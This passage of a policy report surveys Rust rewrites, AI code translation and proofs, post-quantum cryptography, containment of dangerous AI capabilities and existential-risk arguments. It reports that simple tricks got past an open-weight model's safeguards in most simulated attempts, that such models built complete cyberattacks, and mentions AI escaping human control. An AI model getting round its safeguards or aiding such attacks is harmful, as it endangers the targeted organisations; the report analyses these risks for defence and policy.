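Rust does not prevent logic errors. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) describes an audit of the Rust versions of Ubuntu's basic commands, which replaced C versions that had been used for decades. The auditors found 113 problems, none of them memory errors. In one, a command meant to stop one program could stop every program the user was running. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, says that Rust fixes only "a few easy bugs", while his colleague Greg Kroah-Hartman thinks it would have prevented 80% of the Linux kernel's past security flaws. Both could be right, since most of those flaws were small mistakes in C.

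### Translating old code with AI

Some old code may still be worth replacing, especially code that reads files from untrusted sources. Wallach quotes an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. In June 2025 DARPA started TRACTOR, a programme in which six teams are trying to automate the translation of C into Rust, with the aim of eliminating memory flaws from C programs.

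Mechanical translation achieves little, because it copies C's way of handling memory into Rust marked "unsafe". AI can restructure the code. Schesch and Ernst (2026), in *Agentic C to Rust translation*, had one AI agent translate each program and a second test the result against the original. The output passed the hidden tests in 325 of 338 TRACTOR cases, compared with 230 without the second agent. But 128 of the cases were versions of a single program, and about half of the resulting Rust was still unsafe, partly because many of the translations had to work with existing C programs.

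Passing tests is weak evidence that a program has been translated correctly. In *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, Hassnain (2026) ran the published translations of eleven AI systems alongside the original C programs and found faulty translations from all eleven. Hassnain counted 160 defects, of which 93 caused wrong answers or crashes on ordinary inputs. The systems' own checks had approved 86 of the faulty translations, and for 81 of these the check had never compared the two programs on an input that would reveal the fault. Several of the systems date from 2024, and newer models should make fewer mistakes, but they will not fix a check that misses the mistakes that remain.

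Translation works best where a project already has thorough tests. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes converting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to Rust from a language that lacks Rust's guarantees. Sumner works for Anthropic and used its model Claude. Claude agents rewrote 535,496 lines in about two days and then spent some 12 hours fixing 1,600 compiler errors, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. The new version was apparently running on millions of devices by July, which Willison (2026) inferred from file names inside Anthropic's coding tool.

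Many old C programs have no such tests. As Wallach says, a team will want evidence before it abandons working code, and producing that evidence is harder than translating the code. In *Memory Safety at Scale*, Rebert (2026) suggests that the industry could finish the job in 2060, or in 2035 if AI speeds up the work ten to a hundred times.

### Proving that a program is correct

Tests can only sample a program's possible inputs. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ of them, far too many to try. Formal verification covers them all with a proof. Somebody first writes a specification, which states in logic what the program must do. For a sorting program, it might require the output to be in ascending order and to contain exactly the same items as the input. Somebody then writes a proof that the program always meets the specification, and a program called a proof checker verifies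 every step.

The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel that researchers in Sydney proved correct in 2009. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, and its proof has about 200,000 lines. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools, or roughly half a working day per line of C. At that rate, proving the 40 million lines of Linux would take about 90,000 person-years. But a small kernel can protect much larger programs. seL4 isolates the programs running on it, so an attacker who takes over one cannot use a flaw in the kernel to reach the rest. Anderson had recommended such designs in 2001.

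AI has made the proofs much less work to produce. In 2024 AutoVerus, a system from Microsoft researchers and others, proved more than 90% of 150 small Rust programs correct, over half of them within 30 seconds. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, who works on the proof checker Lean, had Claude rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean and prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. The firm Runtime Verification has rewritten a piece of Linux's C code in Rust and used Lean to prove safety properties for every possible input.

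AI is well suited to writing proofs because a proof checker rejects every wrong attempt, so the AI can try thousands of times without anyone reading the failures. An expert has to work out whether an AI-written patch is any good.

People still have to read the specification. If a specification for sorting left out the requirement that the output contain the same items as the input, a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. Specifying what a browser should do is far harder than defining a sorted list, and an AI that wrote both the program and its specification could make the same mistake in each.

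Proofs also depend on the hardware working as described. In 2018 researchers revealed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in processors that let one program infer another's secrets from tiny differences in timing. Wallach notes that rewriting all C and C++ in Rust would not have stopped them. A proof about a program also cannot prevent an employee from giving a password to a caller who claims to be from the IT department.

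The checking can also go wrong. One of the systems Hassnain tested, VERT, used a verifier to compare each translation with the original. It recorded 90 passes, but the verifier never reached the line that made the comparison in any of them. One of the translations it passed was supposed to calculate n(2n − 1) but calculated n², giving 9 instead of 15 when n is 3. Proof checkers such as Lean are much more reliable, because every proof must pass through a small core that many people have examined. But a program also depends on software outside the proof. When a researcher later tested Morrison's compression library with AI help, the proved code had no memory errors, but the software that runs Lean programs did.

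### Encryption that depends on a hard problem

Firefox uses some encryption code that researchers have proved correct. The proof shows that the code computes the intended formula, but nobody has proved that an attacker cannot reverse the formula. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of factoring. A computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers in an instant. No published method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a reasonable time, but a faster method may exist.

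In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly. Such a machine could break the public-key methods in common use, which let strangers agree on a secret key or sign documents over the internet. Nobody has built a big enough one, but NIST, the US standards institute, began looking for replacements in 2016 and published the first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. The main one for agreeing on keys, ML-KEM, relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. NIST's draft timetable would have phased out the older methods between 2030 and 2035.

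On 2 December 2026 the US government called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight large technology companies supported the call the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI revealed part of the reason. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The two companies had told the government, which referred to the discoveries in its announcement. They say the weaknesses have always existed, pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

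They have not said which algorithms are weak, how the models found the weaknesses or exactly when. The recommended remedy suggests that older public-key methods are involved, since the new standards replace those. Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, and the Financial Times reported that it does not break RSA with 2,048-bit keys, a standard size. Outsiders cannot judge how close the weaknesses are to enabling a practical attack.

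Both companies had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but they now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. They argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and that slowing such research would not stop adversaries. The companies made these discoveries separately within months of each other, which makes it more likely that somebody else will too.

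Encryption that relies on a hard problem can fail suddenly. In 2022 NIST was still considering SIKE, a candidate whose design had survived about a decade of study, when two mathematicians in Belgium broke it in about an hour on a single processor core, using a theorem published in 1997. A long record of resisting attack shows only that the methods people have tried do not work. The hazard rate can look close to zero for decades and then jump when somebody tries a new method.

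A new encryption algorithm cannot protect messages that an attacker has already recorded. The cryptographer Michele Mosca reasoned that if data must stay secret for X years and changing the encryption takes Y years, the old encryption must remain unbroken for X + Y years. A hospital that needs 20 years of secrecy and takes five years to migrate relies on its old encryption for 25 years. Migrating in one year would only reduce that to 21 years.

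Using one standard everywhere also concentrates the risk. Most software repairs involve one program at a time, whereas a break in ML-KEM would expose browsers, banks and messaging services together. One precaution is to combine an old method with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. If each has a 1% chance of failing per year and the failures are independent, then over ten years each has about a 10% chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is about 1%. But an AI system good at the mathematics behind encryption might break both, a common-cause failure. If the December weaknesses affect the older method in such a pair, much of the protection already comes from the newer one. In 2025 NIST chose HQC, which relies on a different mathematical problem, as a backup for ML-KEM.

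A backup is useful only to organizations that can switch to it. They need to know where they use each algorithm, keep tested replacements ready, and be able to update equipment that may stay in service for decades. This work is a form of containment, and like other forms it weakens over time. Researchers broke MD5, a method used in digital signatures, in 2004. Eight years later, investigators discovered that the spying program Flame had exploited a weakness in MD5 to forge a Microsoft signature. The forgery worked because part of Microsoft's system still accepted MD5.

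The ability to switch algorithms can help an attacker. In 2015 researchers showed that they could trick many browsers and websites into using deliberately weak encryption from the 1990s, when American law restricted the export of anything stronger. The software still supported this encryption years after anyone needed it. An organization that moves to the new standards must therefore also turn off the old algorithms, which may cut off customers and machines that have not yet moved.

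## Keeping dangerous AI capabilities from spreading

Safer software and encryption limit the harm an attacker can do with a capable AI model. Governments and companies could also try to keep attackers from getting such models. Supporters of this containment cite nuclear inspection as a precedent, since a bomb needs uranium or plutonium and both are hard to get. Critics doubt that anything needed to build AI will stay hard to get.

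### Guarding chips and models

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the most detailed case for control. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They want to deny terrorists and small hostile states any AI that could help them make a bioweapon or shut down a power grid. Algorithms and data are easy to copy, but training a leading model takes a huge number of advanced chips, which few companies can make. The three therefore want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium".

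A seller would need a licence that names the chips and the buyer, and owners would have to report every resale or move. Officials would visit data centres, leave tamper-evident cameras there and supervise the scrapping of old chips. A chip can also estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing the signals it exchanges with several landmarks. That is usually enough to identify the country. The chip could shut down if it was in the wrong country or failed to receive a regular cryptographic permission to continue. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that some smuggled chips would still work.

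A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, doesn't need the chips that trained it. The three authors want companies to limit which employees can reach the weights and to vet those who can. They think it implausible that a company could keep out a superpower's spies. They worry more about the weights being published, because nobody can recall an open-weight model. They propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as good at virology as an expert. Companies that run models on their own servers would have to detect and refuse dangerous requests, much as DNA suppliers screen orders.

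Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, also wants containment but thinks history offers little precedent for it. In *Containment for AI* (2024), he notes that Europe had one printing press in the 1440s and about 1,000 fifty years later. He believes every foundational technology gets cheaper and spreads, with nuclear weapons at best a partial exception. He still calls containment "the only answer", but he uses the term to cover regulation, safety engineering, treaties, company culture and public pressure as well as restricting access, and he describes the whole programme as a first step. His essay is more convincing about the need for containment than about how to achieve it. If AI will spread anyway, the most important measures are those that still work after it has spread.

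### Why limits on a fixed ability weaken

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, accepts that AI could help terrorists do enormous harm, but in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) she rejects indefinite control as the answer. She distinguishes between two kinds of target. Frontier targets are the best models of the moment, which cost more every year and which few organizations can build. Fixed-capability targets are set levels of ability, such as guiding a novice through an attack on the power grid. The first model to reach such a level may be very expensive, but later ones reach it for much less. Terrorism is a fixed-capability problem, because an attacker needs only a model that is good enough, not the best one.

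*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes how the cost of matching OpenAI's GPT-3 fell. The computing needed to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3. If costs keep falling tenfold every two years, a capability that costs $100 million to reach today will cost $1 million in four years and $100,000 in six. Officials trying to keep it rare would have to watch a few companies at first, then thousands, and eventually private individuals.

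Toner asks the reader to imagine bombs needing less uranium every year. Eventually anyone with a large plot of land would be a suspect, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective. Tracking AI chips has the same weakness. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from no more than a year earlier.

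Some people reply that defenders will always have better AI than terrorists do. Toner thinks this helps somewhat, but only if somebody has built the better AI into the defences of hospitals and power companies before an attack.

### How long the adaptation buffer lasts

Toner calls the time between a capability appearing in the best models and becoming widely available an adaptation buffer. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She favours lengthening it, either by delaying wide release or by forecasting new abilities earlier so that preparation can start sooner. She therefore disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues mainly about how long to restrict a dangerous ability. She would restrict it for as long as the burden is small and use the time to prepare, whereas they want to keep it from terrorists indefinitely.

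Researchers estimate the buffer by checking the age of the closed models that the best open-weight models now match. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability in two ways. It gave models 70 short tasks, some manageable for a data analyst and others meant for experts. It also had them attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models four months older on the short tasks and one nearly seven months older on the network. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), Barry used an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests.

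| Published | Source | Ability | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking, models released in January–September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking, leading models of mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

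It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that it was, but Barry's later figure is no lower than AISI's, and the two used different tests. Both figures depend on benchmarks, and Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust than open ones with similar scores, which would make the real lag longer. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have overestimated their lag. First impressions are even less reliable. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as able to match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at working independently. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 and found it similar to the older Opus 4.6 at hacking and similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

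The clearest case is the hacking ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview in April 2026. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that comparable models "have now arrived". Anthropic's researchers found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Its developer, Z.ai, had added several layers of protection, but critics told the journalists Baptista and Chen that such protections become harder to enforce once people can download and alter a model.

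So the restriction delayed the spread of these capabilities by a little over five months. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, though, and other tests suggest that GLM-5.3 has only some of the capabilities Anthropic held back. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 multi-stage attacks. It completed three at least once, a record for an openly available model but still behind the leaders. It was out by mid-September and, by Barry's measure, trails closed models by six or seven months, so this measure also places it level with closed models from before Mythos Preview.

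The open models improved quickly over that summer. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), GLM-5.2 completed an average of 11 of the 32 steps in an attack on the simulated network. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released a month later, averaged 17 and once completed the whole attack. The best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 was further behind at the most dangerous task, taking full control of a program through a known flaw. It failed on all 41 flaws in the test, while the best models succeeded on about 20. The network had no defenders watching it, so these results apply more to small, poorly defended companies than to banks.

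### What has to happen in the meantime

Toner's suggestions for the buffer include helping power and water operators rework their security, putting the best AI into defensive software before attackers have anything as good, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, she suggests screening DNA orders, developing vaccines that work against many viruses, and stockpiling protective equipment. Bernardi and colleagues sort such measures by when they interrupt an attack. Avoidance makes an attack harder or riskier to attempt, for instance through agreements to prosecute hackers across borders. Defence makes the attempt more likely to fail. Remedy limits the damage once an attack has succeeded, as spare transformers and rehearsed repair plans would after an attack on the grid. Remedies have the advantage of working whichever model the attacker used.

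In a simple model, half of all organizations make the necessary changes in six months, half of the rest in the next six, and so on. When a five-month buffer ends, 56% are still exposed. Doubling the buffer to ten months cuts that to 31%, and so does halving the time organizations take. Restricting access for longer and speeding up the defences can therefore achieve the same reduction, so someone who can do only one should choose whichever takes fewer resources.

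Adaptation can be slow, as it has been in biology. In early 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological threats, which Toner took to mean the buffer had begun. The new American rule on DNA screening takes effect in October 2027, more than two and a half years after that warning. If open-weight models trailed in biology by as much as they do in hacking, attackers would have had this ability for about two years by then. AISI warns against applying its results to other fields, so the real figure could be quite different.

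Some attacks may leave no time to adapt. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open releases, who says that hospitals can't change their tactics within a week as ransomware gangs can. If a virus spreads fast, even a vaccine ready in 100 days would come too late for many people. Toner concedes much of this. She is pessimistic about humanity's chances if several such dangers arrive within a few years, and she notes that a new technique could suddenly make already released models much better at hacking. These are good reasons to accept the proposed ban on open-weight models with a virologist's skills, even if it only delays them, because a few extra years help most where defences take longest to build. The ban would hinder students and scientists who would use such models to fight disease, though companies could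 give vetted researchers access.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor express the view that strict control has much wider drawbacks. Enforcing it would take extraordinary powers and would leave AI in the hands of a few companies. A society that relied on a few models would have a few points at which everything could fail. If an attacker obtained a dangerous model anyway, people would have had little practice in defending themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that help whether or not the worst forecasts are right, and most of Toner's list meets that test. Their objection is strong against permanent control, but weaker against a delay of a year or two, which hardly gives anyone time to become complacent, and weaker still where the first attack might kill millions.

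### Halting work on superintelligence

Toner limits her argument to people misusing AI. She is much less confident that society could adapt to machines that are more capable than people and escape human control. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) write about that danger in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a superintelligence built with present methods would most likely kill everyone, whoever built it. If they are right, keeping the technology from terrorists won't help if responsible companies still build it.

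In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, four of the institute's researchers (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) draft a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training. They measure scale in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of those above 10²². Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and outside estimates for its successor, GPT-4, are around 2 × 10²⁵. Owners would have to register any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s and house it where inspectors could monitor it. As in the 1946 plan for atomic energy, keeping the equipment outside this system would itself be a violation.

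The two limits fit together. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, of which a well-run training job uses perhaps 40%. Sixteen of them would therefore need

10²⁴ / (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about five years, to reach the banned level. A cheat with a cluster small enough to escape registration would make very slow progress.

But as algorithms improve, reaching a given performance takes less computing. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the amount needed had been halving about every eight months. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train today. After ten halvings, or less than seven years, it would take about 10²⁴, and developers could build it without breaking the limit. The coalition could lower the limit, but it would then have to watch ever smaller clusters, because every four halvings would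 cut the number of chips needed by a factor of sixteen.

The draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. If the ban slowed the halving to once every two years, the same erosion would take twenty years instead of seven. The ban would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, since people can do some of the research with a few computers or none. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that it is difficult to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. Models can also improve a lot without a larger base model. Z.ai built *GLM-5.3* on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and further training more than doubled its scores at exploiting flaws. The draft treaty has a separate, lower limit for such training, but people could keep applying better methods to the open-weight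 models they already have.

Toner's argument also applies here, although she exempts attempts to control the frontier. While AI is advancing, only the few richest developers could be first to build a superintelligence, so it is a frontier target. Once a halt stops the frontier from advancing, superintelligence becomes a fixed capability that gets cheaper to build as methods improve. The halt can then last only as long as it holds back research too. The treaty's drafters come close to saying this. They believe the treaty would be enough if governments adopted it today, but that new methods could reduce its effect, and they admit that the political will does not yet exist.

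They intend the halt to last until development can proceed without these risks, and Scher describes its purpose as buying time to find safe methods. In this report's terms, it is containment while people look for a decisive fix. It has no end date, so it would continue if nobody found safe methods. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, organized a public statement in October 2025 that sets two conditions for lifting a ban: broad scientific agreement that superintelligence would be safe, and strong public support.

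Whether such a halt is worthwhile depends mostly on how dangerous one thinks it would be to build superintelligence now. If a thirty-year halt has a 2% chance each year of failing because somebody secretly builds superintelligence, it has a 55% chance of lasting. For a pessimist who thinks building superintelligence today carries a 95% risk of disaster, and that thirty years of research would cut this to 20%, the halt raises the chance of avoiding disaster from 5% to 46%. That makes it well worthwhile, even though it might fail. For an optimist who puts today's risk at 5% and expects research to cut it to 1%, the chance rises from 95% to 97%, and the halt may well not be worthwhile because it could delay the benefits of superintelligence by up to thirty years.

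This calculation leaves out the danger of enforcing the halt. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that signatories would have to be ready to destroy an unmonitored data centre in a country that refused to stop, even one with nuclear weapons. The bombing of Iran's nuclear sites suggests that governments threatened in this way would start to hide their chips. Some people would prefer to begin with measures that only keep a halt possible, such as registering chips. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, advises against this on the grounds that the danger probably won't become much clearer before it is too late. But a full halt would also have to start with registration, and far more governments might agree to that step.

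### What governments have adopted

By December 2026 no government had agreed to halt work on superintelligence or banned the release of open-weight models. The laws in force mostly require caution and transparency from the largest developers. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must test it, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. These duties still apply if the developer releases the weights. A Californian law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish their safety plans for models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Both thresholds suit rules aimed at frontier models, but they will miss a growing number of dangerous models if better methods keep reducing the computing that a given ability requires.

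The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, though in December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its fairly powerful H200 there. American firms have needed a licence to supply Z.ai since January 2025. Z.ai still produced GLM-5.3, so the controls have not kept Chinese developers from coming within months of the leaders, though they may partly explain why a gap remains.

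In June 2026, intelligence officials from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI was only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios reported that the Trump administration was still debating at the time how Anthropic should release its next models. The White House later set up a voluntary review of leading closed models for hacking risks. The Next Web reported in August that the review did not cover open models, which developers cannot withdraw if a danger is discovered after release.

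## Proposals for one safeguard against every technological danger

A safeguard against one technological danger may not protect against another. A ban on large AI training runs, for example, would not stop anyone from making a virus. Even a world that dealt with every known danger separately would face ones that nobody has discovered yet. Some people have therefore looked for a single safeguard against all of them, such as worldwide policing or a superintelligent AI.

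### Why the risk has to keep falling

If one danger carries a yearly chance of disaster that never falls, the disaster is almost certain to happen eventually. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord concludes that humanity needs "existential security", a state in which the total risk of extinction, or of a collapse with no possible recovery, is low and stays low. He puts the risk for this century at about one in six. If every later century were as dangerous, humanity would have about a 16% chance of lasting a thousand years. If the risk halved each century instead, the chance of lasting forever would be about 70%. The risk has to keep falling but need not reach zero. Ord names no single measure that would ensure this.

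Some philosophers go on to argue that making extinction slightly less likely would do far more good than fighting poverty or disease, as Harris explains in *Summary*. David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, objects that a high estimate of the risk makes this harder to believe, not easier. In a simple version of his model, every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and carries the same risk, r. People who get through this century can then expect 1/r centuries in all, counting this one. With a risk of one in six, that is six centuries. Removing this century's risk completely gives them an extra one-in-six chance of having those six centuries, and the gain is

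r × (v/r) = v,

or one century's worth of value. The answer is the same for any r. Cutting the risk by a single percentage point is worth a whole century if the lasting risk is 1%, but only 0.06 of a century if it is one in six.

The gain becomes enormous only if the danger is temporary. If the risk drops to 0.01% a century from next century, humanity can expect to last about 10,000 centuries if it survives this one, and removing this century's risk is worth about 1,700 centuries. That figure falls to about 320 if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, and to about 50 if it lasts twenty. Pessimists therefore need the time of perils hypothesis, the idea that today's danger will pass and lasting safety will follow. Thorstad thinks the evidence for this is poor.

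Thorstad's critics reply that they don't need to be confident that the risk will fall. By the same arithmetic, even a 1% chance that it drops next century makes this century's safety worth about 17 centuries. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* points out that anyone who rejects this conclusion must think the chance of ever getting the risk close to zero is itself close to zero. *Extinction risk and longtermism* adds that even a constant risk might be very low. The economist Nicholas Stern assumed 0.1% a year, and Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that is at least ten times too high. Anyone who finds 0.1% and 0.01% equally credible should expect a future of about 5,500 years, the average of the 1,000 and 10,000 years those risks imply. A constant risk of 0.018% a year, much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's, would give the same expected future.

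These are good replies on whether safety is worth paying for. But Thorstad's model also shows that fixing one danger achieves little if the others remain. Permanently removing a tenth of a one-in-six risk per century lengthens the expected future from six centuries to 6.7.

### Growing out of danger

The risk might fall without any single fix if richer societies spend more on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give two reasons to expect this. First, faster development shortens the time spent at each level of technology. Suppose a society needs 100 years to get from its first dangerous inventions to good defences against them, and faces a 0.5% risk of catastrophe in each of those years. It has a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period. If it develops twice as fast, the chance rises to 78%. If it stops developing halfway, it remains in danger permanently.

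The second reason is that people care less about extra consumption as they get richer. Giving up $1,000 a year is much harder for someone who earns $10,000 than for someone who earns $100,000, but both would lose everything in a catastrophe. A rich society should therefore be willing to spend a larger share of its income on safety. Risk would then rise at first and fall later, as pollution has done in some countries. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

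The first argument works only if the danger comes from time spent at a given level of technology. If each new invention instead carries a one-time risk, a society encounters the same inventions however fast it advances, and advancing faster leaves less time to make each one safe. The second argument works only if safety stays affordable. In an earlier version of the model, Aschenbrenner found that a catastrophe may be impossible to avert if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and research brings rapidly diminishing returns.

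The model also assumes that a single planner chooses for everyone, and no such planner exists. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objects that fear of falling behind a rival can make countries spend on dangerous technology however rich they are. The Cold War supports this objection, since the United States and the Soviet Union both grew richer in the 1950s while they built thousands of nuclear weapons.

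### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks only luck has kept them from drawing a black one.

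In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom asks the reader to imagine that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Governments could hardly have confiscated all the world's glass and metal, and they could not have kept the method secret for long because other scientists would have discovered it. Real bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, but nobody knew that before doing the physics.

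His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than 50% lasting over a decade. Today, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and nothing can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability.

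| Type | Bostrom's example | Who causes the disaster | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from household materials | The few people who want to | Very effective policing in every country |
| 2a | Whichever country strikes first escapes retaliation | A powerful state, out of fear or for gain | Global governance |
| 2b | The climate warms by 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C | Millions of people who each do a little harm for gain | Global governance and ordinary regulation |
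| 0 | A physics experiment turns the Earth into another form of matter | Scientists who think the experiment is safe | Caution by everyone able to run it |

The last type involves a kind of mistake that experts do make, although it sounds far-fetched. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test, expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not react. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had earlier calculated whether a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, and fortunately they were right that it could not.

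Bostrom finds the milder remedies inadequate. Stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe. Persuading half of the people who want to destroy civilization to change their minds would cut the risk from Type 1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10%. Nobody knows how many such people it would take to cause a disaster, and it could be one or many thousands. If the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning four factors of ten, there is only about a 7.5% chance that there are enough such people now but would be too few if their number were halved.

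This leaves preventive policing and global governance. As an example of such policing, Bostrom describes a world where everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software monitors the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He estimates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He thinks this system and a body able to make every state comply would together stabilize most vulnerabilities and make it safe to continue research.

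Such a system would have to be extremely accurate. Bostrom supposes that more than one person in a million might try to destroy a city if it were easy, or at least 8,000 people worldwide. A system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in 1,000 would accuse 8 million, or 1,000 for every real plotter. He thinks that after losing a few cities the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for each plotter, but even that would require a false-alarm rate of at most one in 10,000. Missed plotters matter more than false alarms. If the police caught 99.9% of the 8,000, eight would still succeed. The world might survive the loss of eight cities, but if a single success could kill billions, a 99% chance of stopping every plotter would require the police to miss no more than about one in 800,000.

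### Who watches the police

Bostrom says it would be unreasonable to feel confident that his hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true. He also does not say that the world should build such a system, and he lists some of the dangers. Mass surveillance would help despots put down revolts and let an intolerant majority persecute people with unusual lives or opinions. A world government would be a single point of failure. If it adopted a harmful ideology, nobody outside would be free to show a better way.

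Critics often miss these qualifications. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* insists that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if one malicious use of a biotechnology could kill billions. The commenter is right that the claim is conditional but states the condition too narrowly. Bostrom writes in his summary that a general ability to deal with inventions that give many people the means of mass destruction would require real-time surveillance of the whole world.

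Bostrom warns that if we wait until a black ball appears to build a surveillance system, there may not be enough time. A laboratory could publish a result one week and a blogger could explain how to misuse it the next, while a reliable system would take years to build. He considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, but admits that whoever came to power could still use it for tyranny. He suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone can use it, and showing each official only the information the task requires.

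His safeguard would be permanent containment, because the monitoring could never stop, and it would concentrate risk in the institution doing the monitoring. If it cut the yearly chance of devastation from 0.5% to 0.1% but added a 0.4% yearly chance of a tyranny that nobody could remove, it would only swap one risk of disaster for an equal risk of another. No one can estimate the chance of such a tyranny well, but many governments have turned into dictatorships over the past century, so there is little reason to put it far below the chance of devastation.

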